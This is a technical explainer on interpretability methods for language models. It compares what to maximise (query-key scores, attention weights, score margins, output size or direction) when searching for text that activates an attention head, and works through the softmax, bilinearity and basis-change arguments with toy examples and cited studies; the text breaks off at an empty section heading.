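# Choosing what to maximise when searching for text that activates an attention head

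## What an attention head computes, and why "maximally active" is ambiguous

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Heads move information from one place in a text to another. At each position, a head forms a weighted mixture of information from that position and the earlier ones, and adds it to what the model already holds there. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, each with its own learned weights.

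Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, often by studying the inputs that activate a part most strongly. They can run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages that produce the highest activations. They can also construct an input, changing it step by step to make a chosen internal quantity, called the target, as large as possible. This second method is called activation maximisation. The choice of target is not obvious for an attention head, because no single number in its computation measures how active the head is.

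### From tokens to the head's output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Every layer then reads from these vectors and adds to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. It has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

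Before a head reads the residual stream, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. The normalised vector that the head reads at position j is x_j. In a deep layer, x_j reflects earlier tokens as well as the token at position j, because heads in earlier layers have moved information between positions.

Take one position i, the query position, which does the attending, and a position j, the key position, to which it may attend. In a left-to-right model j is never later than i, though the two may coincide. The head multiplies x_i by one learned matrix to get a query vector, and x_j by another to get a key vector:

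q_i = W_Q x_i  and  k_j = W_K x_j

Both vectors are short, often 64 or 128 components. The attention score is their dot product, divided by the square root of their length d_k so that longer vectors do not automatically produce larger scores:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

The score can be any number, positive or negative. There is one for every key position open to the query, and the softmax function turns them all into attention weights:

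a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), with m running over all positions up to i

Every weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights for one query sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention pattern is the set of weights for one query, or for every query in a text.

So far the head has settled only how much each position counts. What it takes from a position depends on two further matrices. One compresses x_j into a short value vector, and the other expands the value vector back to the width of the residual stream. The result is the source vector:

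u_j = W_O W_V x_j

The head output at position i is the sum of the source vectors, each scaled by its attention weight, and the head adds this sum to the residual stream:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij u_j

If the three positions in the small example above had source vectors (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the output would be about (2.00, 0.24). Implementations usually mix the value vectors before applying W_O, which gives the same output because the operations are linear.

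### The QK and OV matrices

The four learned matrices work in pairs. W_Q and W_K affect the score only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK matrix, which turns two residual-stream vectors into one attention score (apart from the division by √d_k). W_V and W_O affect the output only through W_O W_V, the OV matrix, which turns an attended vector into what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues introduced this regrouping because it separates two questions that the usual notation combines: which position the head moves information from, and what information it moves. In models with rotary position embeddings, the effective QK matrix also changes with the distance between i and j, because these models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

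Elhage and colleagues illustrate the division with heads they found in small one-layer models. Tokenisers often store a name with the space before it as one token, " Ralph", but split the same name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. The heads attend from the fragment "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and then raise the probability that "alph" comes next. The QK matrix matches "R" to " Ralph", and the OV matrix produces the push towards "alph". For a given attention weight, that push would be the same whatever token stood at the query position.

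They also describe a thought experiment in which a model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones, so each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. In practice, the QK and OV matrices both affect the head's output, since the attention weights multiply the source vectors. But a score does not depend on the OV matrix, so a search that maximises a score can find a pair of positions that match perfectly even though the head moves almost nothing between them.

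### One number for a neuron, many for a head

Comparing an attention head with a neuron shows where the ambiguity comes from. A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers takes in the vector at one position and produces one number, its activation n. The layer multiplies n by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream at the same position. The size of the neuron's output is |n| times the length of w, and its output along any direction d is n times the dot product of w and d. When n is positive, both are proportional to n, so maximising the activation also maximises the size of the output and the output along every direction that has a positive dot product with w. The only choice left is the position at which to read n.

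None of this applies to a head. A text of 12 tokens gives a head 78 attention scores, one for every permitted pair of positions, and 12 output vectors, each as wide as the residual stream. In *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a neuron writes along a single direction while a head can write unrelated things along different ones. This is one reason they find heads harder to visualise than neurons. Two output vectors of the same length may therefore have quite different effects on the rest of the model.

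Studies that examine both neurons and heads have to deal with this difference. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for components whose activity rises as a text becomes more like a story. They used each neuron's activation directly, but they had to define a measure for heads and chose the length of the output vector. They then switched off the selected components and checked whether the model's predictions worsened more on the more story-like texts. Across three models, the correlation between this damage and story-likeness was between 0.65 and 0.84 for neurons, and −0.01, 0.13 and 0.27 for heads.

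Heads may matter less for narrative. The sets of heads were also tiny (2, 3 and 28 heads, compared with thousands of neurons), and output length may be the wrong quantity for finding the heads that do matter. A study that uses only one definition of head activity cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Four candidate targets

The steps of the forward pass suggest four quantities that one might reasonably maximise:

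- a single query-key score, s_ij, for a chosen query position and key position;
- the sharpness of the attention pattern, meaning how far the weights of query i concentrate on few positions;
- the size of the head's output, ‖o_i‖, the length of the output vector;
- the output along a chosen direction, d · o_i, where d is a unit vector in the residual stream.

These measures depend on different parts of the computation. The score involves only one pair of positions. Sharpness depends on all of a query's scores, but not on what the attended positions contribute. Size and output along a direction both depend on the attention weights and the source vectors, but only the latter depends on the output's direction.

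Researchers had to choose what to maximise before transformers existed. *Feature Visualization (2017)*, an article on image networks, traces the basic method to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues and treats what one wants examples of as the core question. Its options include a neuron at one place in the image, the same neuron across the whole image, an entire layer, and the score for an output class. The network in that article had no attention heads, so the list cannot simply be transferred to them.

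Any target must reduce each text to one number so that the search can rank texts. An image search can start from random noise and nudge every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the target. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies a little way from "dog" in the direction of "cat". *ContextBench (2025)*, a benchmark for this kind of search, gives the discreteness of tokens as the reason image methods are hard to adapt to language. Earlier researchers tried to optimise the token vectors as if they were continuous and then take the nearest real tokens, but *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that this last step can lose much of the activation.

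A discrete search instead replaces one token of the text at a time, runs the model, and keeps the new text if the target value has increased. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 2 × 10⁵⁶ twelve-token texts are possible. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so most methods use gradients to shortlist promising swaps.

For neurons, the approach can find triggers that a scan of ordinary text would probably miss. Thompson and colleagues used it to study a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it. They also found that two such phrases in a row, as in "i.e. for example", activate the neuron more strongly than either does alone.

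### What published comparisons exist

No published study appears to run a token search for all four targets on the same heads of a language model. Thompson and colleagues maximised neurons, output scores for particular next tokens, and random directions in the residual stream. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) applied a more recent search method, *ADAPT*, to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Like a neuron, such a feature has one activation per position, which they read at the last token. Neither study searched for text that activates a head.

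The nearest comparison is *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve measures of inactivity on ordinary text. Some use attention weights, such as the average weight on the first token or the entropy of the pattern (low entropy means a sharp pattern). Others use the length of the value vectors or of the head's output before the matrix W_O. On Llama 3.1 8B, with each measure's threshold set to flag about a tenth of the heads, even the two measures that agreed best had an overlap of only 0.58 (the heads flagged by both as a share of those flagged by either). The study also removed the flagged heads from 14 models and tested the models on a multiple-choice benchmark. In eight of them, the best measure was the head's average output length relative to the other heads in its layer. This is fair evidence that the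 choice of measure changes which heads count as inactive. The experiment did not test how the measures behave on text that a search has built to maximise one of them.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, come closer to comparing size with direction. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. They ranked its heads by output along the direction that separates the two classes, by share of contribution to the residual stream, and by a product of the two, then removed the top six heads under each ranking. The effects were all small, and the ranking with the largest effect depended on which examples were used to select the heads. With correctly detected attacks, removing the heads ranked highest by the product lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.014,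 compared with 0.009 for direction alone and 0.007 for contribution alone. With correctly cleared harmless prompts, the score fell by 0.015 for direction alone and by 0.009 for each of the other two rankings.

*Contribution Weights (2026)* also combines several quantities, scoring each attended token by its attention weight, the length of its vector and the alignment of that vector with the head's output. The measure divides an output the head has already produced among the attended tokens, and the paper does not use it to search for text.

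*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) applied activation maximisation to keys, queries and values in transformers that process images. This produced high-frequency noise that looked much the same for early and deep layers, while the same method produced recognisable textures and objects for features of the feed-forward layers. The paper's explanation is that the model's keys, queries and values pack many concepts into 768 components, whereas the feed-forward layer has 3,072. The result may not carry over to text. It is also weak evidence about query-key scores, because a score combines all the components of a query and a key, rather than measuring a single component of a key vector.

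Claims about how the four targets compare under a token search therefore have to rest mainly on the formulas.

### A toy head with four texts

A small invented example is enough to test intuitions about the targets. The residual stream has two components, so every source vector is a pair of numbers. In each of four texts, A to D, one query attends to three positions: a start token, a key token of interest and one other token. The scores are already divided by √d_k.

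| Text | Scores (start, key, other) | Source vector of start | Source vector of key | Source vector of other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 8 | (0.1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| B | 6, 0, 0 | (0.1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| C | 0, 4, 0 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
| D | 0, 3, 0 | (0.1, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |

The chosen direction d is (1, 0), so the output along it is simply the first component of the output vector.

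The start token's source vector is short in every text, as in real models. The opening token of a text is often an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but contributes little to the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models (2024)* reports that in the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector that the opening token contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

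These inputs fix the value of all four targets for every text. Which of the four texts activates the head most?

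## Maximising one query-key score: before or after the softmax

The key token's score before the softmax is highest in text A, at 8, compared with 4 in text C. But after the softmax, the key token in text A receives only 42% of the query's attention, because the other token also scores 8 and the start token scores 7. In text C, the key token receives 96% because the two competing tokens score 0.

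Anyone who wants to maximise a query-key score therefore has to decide where to measure it. Before the softmax, the target is the raw score s_ij. After the softmax, it is the attention weight a_ij. One can also measure the score against its competitors, which gives the score margin:

M_ij = s_ij − log Σ_{m≠j} exp(s_im)

The subtracted term is close to the highest competing score when one competitor scores far above the rest. It also grows with the number of competitors, because n competitors that all score c give c + log n.

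| Text | Raw score of key | Attention weight of key | Score margin of key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.42 | −0.31 |
| B | 0 | 0.002 | −6.00 |
| C | 4 | 0.96 | 3.31 |
| D | 3 | 0.91 | 2.31 |

The weight and the margin put the four texts in the same order, and they would do so for any set of texts. Dividing the weight by the attention that goes elsewhere, and taking the logarithm, gives exactly the margin:

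log( a_ij / (1 − a_ij) ) = M_ij

The margin is thus the log-odds of the attention weight, so at a margin of 0 the key position receives half of the query's attention. For a single pair of positions, the text with the largest margin also has the largest weight, but a different text may have the largest raw score.

### A high score without attention

Suppose every score of one query rises by the same constant c. Each exponential in the softmax then grows by the factor e^c, in the numerator and the denominator alike, and the factor cancels:

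exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_m exp(s_im + c) = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Adding 10 to all three scores in text B would give its key token a raw score of 10, higher than any in the table, but the token's weight would stay at 0.002. The margin would not change either, because the score and the term subtracted from it would both rise by 10.

Such constants occur in real models, many of which add a learned bias vector b to every key, so that k_j = W_K x_j + b. This adds the same constant, q_i · b / √d_k, to every score of query i. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that this bias has no effect on attention. To check the result on trained language models, they replaced all the key biases in versions of RoBERTa and BART with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and ran 100 Wikipedia sentences through the models. No value in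 the final layer changed by more than 10⁻⁴, which they attributed to rounding. Replacing the query biases in a similar way changed some of these values by more than 10 in the smaller RoBERTa model. The researchers also trained GPT-2 with and without key biases, and the average test loss was 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without.

A search that maximises the raw score and is allowed to change the query token can find a query vector that points along b, which raises the score of every key without changing the attention pattern. The same can happen without a bias if the keys in a text share a large component.

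The argument needs two qualifications. Some models with rotary position embeddings add the key bias before rotating the keys, so the bias contributes a different amount at each distance and affects the attention pattern. The argument also assumes the standard softmax. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports training a GPT-2 model with softmax-1, a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator, which allows a query's attention weights to sum to less than 1. In that model, adding a constant to all the scores changes the weights, and the margin has to include the extra 1 among the competitors.

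A longer query vector also inflates the raw score. Unlike an added constant, it changes the attention pattern, because it multiplies the differences between scores. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) gives the corresponding theorem, that multiplying all scores by a positive factor changes how concentrated the attention is. But a longer query can't break a tie between two tokens. Doubling the query vector in text A would raise the key's score from 8 to 16 but its weight only from 0.42 to 0.47. However long the query became, the weight would stay below 0.5, because the other token's score would rise equally.

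These problems don't arise for one query in one fixed text, where the raw score, the weight and the margin all rank the key positions in the same order. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) used raw scores in this setting to read answers to multiple-choice questions from inside language models. They took the query at the last token of the prompt, computed its dot product with the key at the end of each answer option, and chose the option with the highest value. In the best case among 24 models, with a head selected on 5% of the questions, this method beat the model's own answers by 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Their score leaves out the rotary position embedding, so the highest-scoring option may not receive the most attention. The experiment supports comparing raw scores within a query, but a token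 search compares them across texts and usually across queries.

### The gradient of the attention weight

The attention weight takes account of the competitors, but it responds very unevenly to changes in the score. Write Z for the sum of all the exponentials of one query, so that a = exp(s) / Z for the chosen key. The quotient rule gives

∂a/∂s = ( exp(s) · Z − exp(s)² ) / Z² = a − a² = a(1 − a)

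This gradient peaks at 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and approaches 0 as the weight approaches 0 or 1. At a weight of 0.01 or 0.99, it is 0.0099. In the toy example, it is 0.24 for text A, 0.034 for text C and 0.0025 for text B. The gradient with respect to a competing score s_m is −a_j a_m, which also approaches 0 when either weight does.

The flat region near 0 matters at the start of a search, when the query probably gives the chosen key little weight. In *LASER*, Duvvuri and Dhillon (2024) found that about 80% of the attention weights in a 2.2-billion-parameter language model were below 10⁻³ during training, and about 20% were below 10⁻⁷. Some of this follows from the length of the text, since a query that can attend to 1,000 positions gives each of them 0.001 on average. With 12 positions the average is 0.083, where the gradient is 0.076, so a search over short texts should often start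 with a larger gradient. Their remedy is a different attention function, which doesn't help someone studying an existing model.

The flat region near 1 matters once the search has made progress. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes it as a problem for training, because the gradient through the softmax vanishes for every token when one weight nears 1 and the others near 0. Heads with large query and key matrices reach this region more easily, because the matrices magnify differences between inputs. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) proves that if the largest singular values of these matrices can grow without limit, some inputs of bounded size bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero.

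Small gradients can cause large errors in analyses of language models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector with its value from another prompt. The method multiplies the change in the vector by a gradient instead of running the model again. In Pythia-12B, it ranked many queries and keys far too low even though replacing them had large effects. In many of these cases, the replacement changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests that the original weight lay in a flat region of the softmax. Recomputing the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key, and using gradients only for the later steps, removed most of the errors on the prompt pair plotted in the paper. The paper ranks components rather than searching for text, but its evidence comes from a language model and isolates the softmax as one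 cause of the errors.

### What the margin changes

The margin has a gradient of exactly 1 with respect to its own score, whatever the attention weight. With respect to a competing score s_m the gradient is

∂M_ij/∂s_im = −a_im / (1 − a_ij)

The margin's gradient with respect to a competitor's score is minus that competitor's share of the attention that the chosen key does not receive. In text C, the two competitors split this attention equally, so each has a gradient of −0.5. The competitors' gradients always sum to −1, which cancels the chosen key's gradient of 1, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the margin unchanged.

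With exact arithmetic and a single pair of positions, a discrete search that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps will choose the same swaps whether it maximises the weight or the margin. By the chain rule, the gradient of the weight with respect to anything in the text equals a(1 − a) times the gradient of the margin. This factor is positive and the same for every candidate swap, so both targets produce the same shortlist. The search also accepts the same swaps after running the model, because a larger margin always means a larger weight.

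The choice does make a difference in three situations, one of which is rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every weight above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so texts with margins of 7 and 12 would tie. In the 32-bit format, ties begin at a margin of about 17. Avoiding them requires computing the margin from the scores, because it can't be recovered from a weight that has been rounded to 1.

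The choice also matters when the target has several terms. Researchers often add a penalty for unnatural text, which must be balanced against the attention term. If the attention term is the weight, its gradient shrinks by a factor of 25 as the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.99, and the penalty dominates the search. If it is the margin, the balance does not depend on how far the search has got. Sums of weights over several queries or heads have the same problem, because weights near 0 or 1 contribute almost no gradient.

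The last is any method whose step size depends on the length of the gradient, such as plain gradient descent on images or continuous token vectors.

With only one competitor, the margin is the difference between two scores. *Copy Suppression* (2023), an analysis of a single head in GPT-2 small, uses this difference to explain why the head attends to one name in a sentence rather than another. Both scores come from the same query, so their difference equals the dot product of the query with the difference between the keys, apart from the usual scaling. The paper can therefore split it into contributions from earlier parts of the model. The full margin is harder to split because its logarithm combines the scores of all the competitors.

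### Raising a share by lowering the rest

An objective with good gradients does not necessarily find more informative text. Both the weight and the margin can rise without the query and key matching any better. For example, a search could raise the weight in text C from 0.96 to 0.99 by lifting the key's score from 4 to about 5.3, or by replacing the other two tokens with tokens that score −1.3. In the second case, the key matches the query no better than before.

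Image researchers met this problem when maximising the outputs of classifiers. A classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, just as it turns attention scores into weights. *Feature Visualization* reports that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the alternatives unlikely. It also reports, from experience, that images optimised for the logit looked better, but gives no measurements to support this visual judgement.

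The article also considers whether the softmax is simply harder to optimise through. If that were the whole explanation, a version with better gradients should have helped. The article reports testing one that uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and it worked no better than the probabilities themselves. This result counts somewhat against the gradient explanation. It is also a reason to be cautious about the margin, which improves the gradient in much the same way and still rewards suppressing competitors.

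Attention is easier to exploit than a classifier in one respect, because a search can replace the tokens competing for attention, whereas the list of classes is fixed. If the search can also choose the query position, it has a trivial solution at the first position, where the query can attend only to itself. The weight there is exactly 1 whatever the token, and the margin is infinite because there are no competitors. A search on the weight or the margin therefore needs a fixed query position and a fixed text length. It also helps to record how much of any rise in the margin came from the key's own score and how much from a fall in the subtracted term. This split is informative only when the query has stayed the same, because a shift common to all the scores would distort both parts equally.

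### Evidence from image transformers

The closest thing to a direct comparison of targets before and after the softmax comes from work on images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) optimised the pixels of a single patch to make the model misclassify the whole image. They argued that the usual loss, computed from the model's classification, makes poor use of attention.

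Their argument starts from the two ways a change in the input can affect a head's output, through the attention weights and through the value vectors. On one natural image, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values (the median over tokens and heads in the first six layers). In a larger measurement over 100 images and all 12 layers, the ratio varied with depth. In the model ViT-B, the gradient through the weights was 27 times smaller in layer 4 but only 4 times smaller in layer 12. The comparison matters most for targets computed from the head's output, because the input can affect them in both ways. If the target is an attention weight, no gradient flows through that head's values.

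Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a second loss, computed from scores before the softmax. One version averages the scores between every query and the key of the optimised patch. The other uses only the query of the class token, an extra token that gathers information for classification. Both versions combine all heads and layers. For comparison, they tested the loss from *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which adds up the attention weights on the patch after the softmax.

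The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each 224 pixels square. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner covered exactly one token. The optimiser took 250 steps, with or without momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The table gives the percentage of patched images that two models still classified correctly, so a lower number means a more effective patch. Without a patch, ViT-B classified 85.0% of the images correctly and DeiT-B 82.0%.

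| Loss | ViT-B | ViT-B, momentum | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.5 | 3.1 | 36.0 | 16.8 |
| With scores from all queries | 5.0 | 0.1 | 35.5 | 19.3 |
| With scores from the class token | 2.6 | 0.1 | 33.7 | 13.1 |
| Patch-Fool loss (weights) | – | 17.5 | – | 52.9 |

The Patch-Fool loss used momentum, so it should be compared with the other momentum results. On ViT-B it left 17.5% of the images correctly classified, against 0.1% for either loss on the scores. On DeiT-B it left 52.9%, against 19.3% and 13.1%. It even did worse than the classification loss alone. The losses on the scores improved on the classification loss less consistently. On DeiT-B with momentum, the version with all queries made the patch slightly weaker.

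Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Patch-Fool loss to small gradients after the softmax. How the losses are combined probably matters too. On DeiT-B, Fu and colleagues found that 22.1% of images survived a patch optimised for the classification loss alone. Adding the attention-weight loss raised this to 63.5%. When they adjusted the gradients so that the two losses no longer worked against each other, the share fell to 19.0%. So a target after the softmax can help slightly if it does not conflict with the classification loss.

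Lovisotto and colleagues also rescaled the queries and keys of each head to an average length of 1 before computing their loss. Without this step, the version with all queries was almost useless. With momentum, ViT-B still classified 81.6% of the images correctly and DeiT-B 78.3%. They attribute this to the losses of different heads no longer being comparable, which is consistent with the fact that the size of raw scores varies between heads for reasons that need not affect the pattern. The results support using rescaled scores rather than weights, but they don't support adding up raw scores from different heads. The experiment did not include the margin.

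Lovisotto and colleagues also tested object detectors, optimising a patch solely for the scores in the first attention layer. In a detector built on the ResNet-101 image network, this patch lowered average precision, a measure of how well the detector finds objects, from 54.4 to 2.1. A patch optimised for the detector's output lowered it only to 31.8. In the version built on the smaller ResNet-50, the results were much closer, at 29.5 for the first patch and 34.9 for the second. A target before the softmax can therefore work without any other loss, but this test did not include a target after the softmax for comparison.

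It is uncertain how far these results apply to text. Pixels change in small steps, where the length of the gradient matters, whereas a token search mainly has to rank the available swaps. The results also all measure errors in classification or detection, not whether a chosen query came to attend to a chosen key, let alone whether the optimised patch reveals what the head normally responds to. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a token search on a language model.

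### Choosing a version

For a search on one query position and one key position, the margin is the best default. It has the same maximum as the attention weight, avoids ties from rounding and keeps a steady balance with any other term in the target. It needs a ceiling, though, because at a margin of 5 the key already receives 99.3% of the attention, and a further rise can hardly change the head's output. Without a ceiling, the search would keep giving up natural wording for a larger margin.

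The attention weight is the better measure when the target is an average over several texts or queries. Suppose one candidate produces margins of 20 and −6 in two contexts, and another produces 3 in both. The first has the higher average margin (7 against 3), but the second has the higher average weight (0.95 against 0.50) and is the only one that attracts attention in both contexts. The weight is also easier to report because it has the same meaning in every head.

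The raw score suits the narrower question of which pairs of tokens the QK matrix matches, regardless of the rest of the text. One can keep the query fixed, so that any constant shift is the same for every candidate key. If the query has to vary, one can subtract its average score over a fixed set of keys recorded from ordinary text. This removes the effect of a key bias, at least without rotary embeddings, and the search cannot improve the result by lowering the scores of other keys in the text. Keeping the query fixed is simpler, but the search then varies only the key token, although the score depends just as much on the query token.

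## Why the score cannot be maximised one position at a time

Written out in full, the score for query position i and key position j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_k

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK matrix. If the key vector x_j stays fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the components of x_i, so doubling x_i doubles the score. If x_i stays fixed, doubling x_j does the same. But doubling both multiplies the score by four. Mathematicians call a function like this bilinear: it is linear in each of its two inputs but not in both together. Learned biases add terms that depend on one side only, and leave the interaction between the two sides as it is.

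Among query vectors of a given length, the one that points along W_QK x_j has the highest score. That direction depends on the key, so no single query is best for every key. Likewise, the best key depends on the query.

### A pair that no single swap improves

Suppose a search can choose between two query tokens and two key tokens, with these scores:

| | Key token 1 | Key token 2 |
|---|---|---|
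| Query token 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Query token 2 | 0 | 9 |

If the current pair scores 5, replacing only the query token or only the key token lowers the score to 0. A search that replaces one token at a time and accepts only improvements therefore stops at 5, although replacing both tokens would give 9.

The reason is visible when one multiplies out the product. Write q and k for the first query and key vectors, Δq and Δk for the changes to them, and leave out the division by √d_k:

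(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk

In the table, the four terms on the right are 5, −5, −5 and 14. Testing the swaps separately measures only the two −5 terms. A gradient taken at the starting pair also leaves out the 14, because it measures the effect of changing one side while the other stays fixed.

The table contains two separate matches, but a search that changes one position at a time can also get stuck when the head has only one. Suppose the head multiplies one number from the query token by one number from the key token, and each number can be −1 or 2. If both start at −1, the score is 1. Changing either number alone to 2 lowers the score to −2, but changing both raises it to 4.

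It is hard to say how many such traps a real head contains. In a table of independent random numbers with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, about 25,000 entries would on average be the largest in both their row and their column, and a search that changed one token at a time could stop at any of them. A table of real scores is far more regular, because all its entries are computed from vectors of 64 or 128 components, so it may contain far fewer traps.

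### Continuous vectors escape the trap

If a search could choose any vectors of fixed length instead of real tokens, changing one side at a time would nearly always work. The explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions:

W_QK = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each u_r is a unit vector on the query side, each v_r is a unit vector on the key side, and the singular value σ_r gives the strength of the pair. The directions on each side are perpendicular to one another, and the pairs run from the strongest to the weakest. *SVD-Attention* (2026), which decomposes individual heads this way, notes that the number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the head dimension and that the query and key directions generally differ. The score becomes

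s_ij = (1/√d_k) Σ_r σ_r (u_r · x_i)(v_r · x_j)

so a pair of directions contributes only if the query vector has a component along u_r and the key vector has one along v_r. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the two directions to a key and a lock.

Now take a key vector y of length 1, find the best query vector x of length 1 for it, then find the best key for that query, and repeat:

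x ← W_QK y / ‖W_QK y‖, then y ← W_QKᵀ x / ‖W_QKᵀ x‖

Apart from rescaling, each full round multiplies the component of y along v_r by σ_r², so the component with the largest singular value outgrows the others. This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the top singular pair. It fails only if the starting vector has no component along v_1, which almost never happens with a random start. If several pairs tie for the largest singular value, the method ends at a combination of them with the same score.

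The table shows how quickly this can work. As a QK matrix, it has 5 and 9 on the diagonal, again without the division by √d_k. If the starting key vector's first component is ten times its second, the best score for that key is 5.06. Each round multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by 81/25, or 3.24. After four rounds the second component is 11 times the first, and the score is 8.97.

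If the key vector started exactly on the first axis, the score would stay at 5, but tilting both vectors by a small angle t would raise it to 5 cos² t + 9 sin² t. Token swaps do not allow such small tilts, so the guarantee for power iteration doesn't apply to a token search.

The top singular value is still useful, because it sets a ceiling on what any search can reach:

s_ij ≤ σ_1 ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ / √d_k

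Once a token search comes close to this ceiling, more searching can raise the score only slightly. A search that stays far below the ceiling may still have worked, because there may be no text that produces vectors pointing along u_1 and v_1. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the matrix and its singular values must be computed separately for each distance between the two positions.

The top pair may also reveal what the head responds to, but this is less certain. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues, from theory and a toy model, that under some conditions training aligns the singular vectors with the features relevant to the head. Where that holds, the top pair is a reasonable guess at the head's strongest match, but someone still has to find text that produces those two directions.

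### Why half of a match has no fixed meaning

Quantities that involve only the query or only the key, such as the third component of the query vector or the length of the key vector, depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Maximising one of them is therefore a flawed way to avoid the problem, though it would make a head look much like a neuron.

Take any invertible matrix A of size d_k by d_k, and replace the query and key vectors by

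q′ = A q and k′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ k

The two matrices cancel in the dot product:

q′ · k′ = qᵀ Aᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ k = q · k

For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. One change of basis adds the second query component to the first and subtracts the first key component from the second. The vectors become (4, 1) and (1, 1), and their dot product is still 5. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) applies the same change to the weights and biases of a head, and every score, attention weight and output stays the same.

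Two models can therefore behave identically on every text even though the text with the largest first query component differs between them. In the example, a search on the original model would maximise the first component, and the same search on the rewritten model would maximise the sum of the first two. With a suitable A, the first component can become any combination of the original ones. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that, for almost all weights, two attention layers without rotary embeddings compute the same function only if they differ by such changes of basis, by similar changes between the value and output matrices, or by the order of their heads.

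The length of a query or key is no safer to maximise than a single component, because it also depends on the basis. Multiplying every query by c and every key by 1/c is a change of basis that alters their lengths but not the attention. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this rescaling in *AttentionViz*, a tool that plots queries and keys together. They found heads in GPT-2 whose average query length was very different from their average key length, and they could choose c freely to make the plots easier to read.

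*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the product of the two weight matrices does not change. Anything computed from that product therefore has a fixed meaning, including the score against a particular key and the component of x_i along the singular vector u_1. This makes a search with a fixed query legitimate, but the search can only find keys that score highly with that query. If the query was a poor choice, its best key may differ greatly from the keys in the head's strongest matches.

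Rotary position embeddings allow fewer changes of basis. They rotate pairs of components between the query and the key in the score, so a change of basis cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair. A head with 128 components has 64 pairs, so the number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which considers only rotations, likewise finds one independent rotation per pair. In these models, a pair's contribution to the score at a given distance is meaningful, but the value of a single component is still arbitrary.

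Some models also normalise each query and key before taking the dot product. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) remarks that normalisation layers generally reduce such symmetries. With this normalisation, a change of basis must preserve length, so rotations and reflections are still allowed but stretching is not. If the model then multiplies each component by its own learned factor, most rotations no longer cancel in the dot product either, and the components are fixed except for their signs and order. Normalisation also means that the score is no longer bilinear in x_i and x_j, but the best query still depends on the key, because a large query component raises the score only if the corresponding key component is large and has the same sign.

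### The early failure with image transformers

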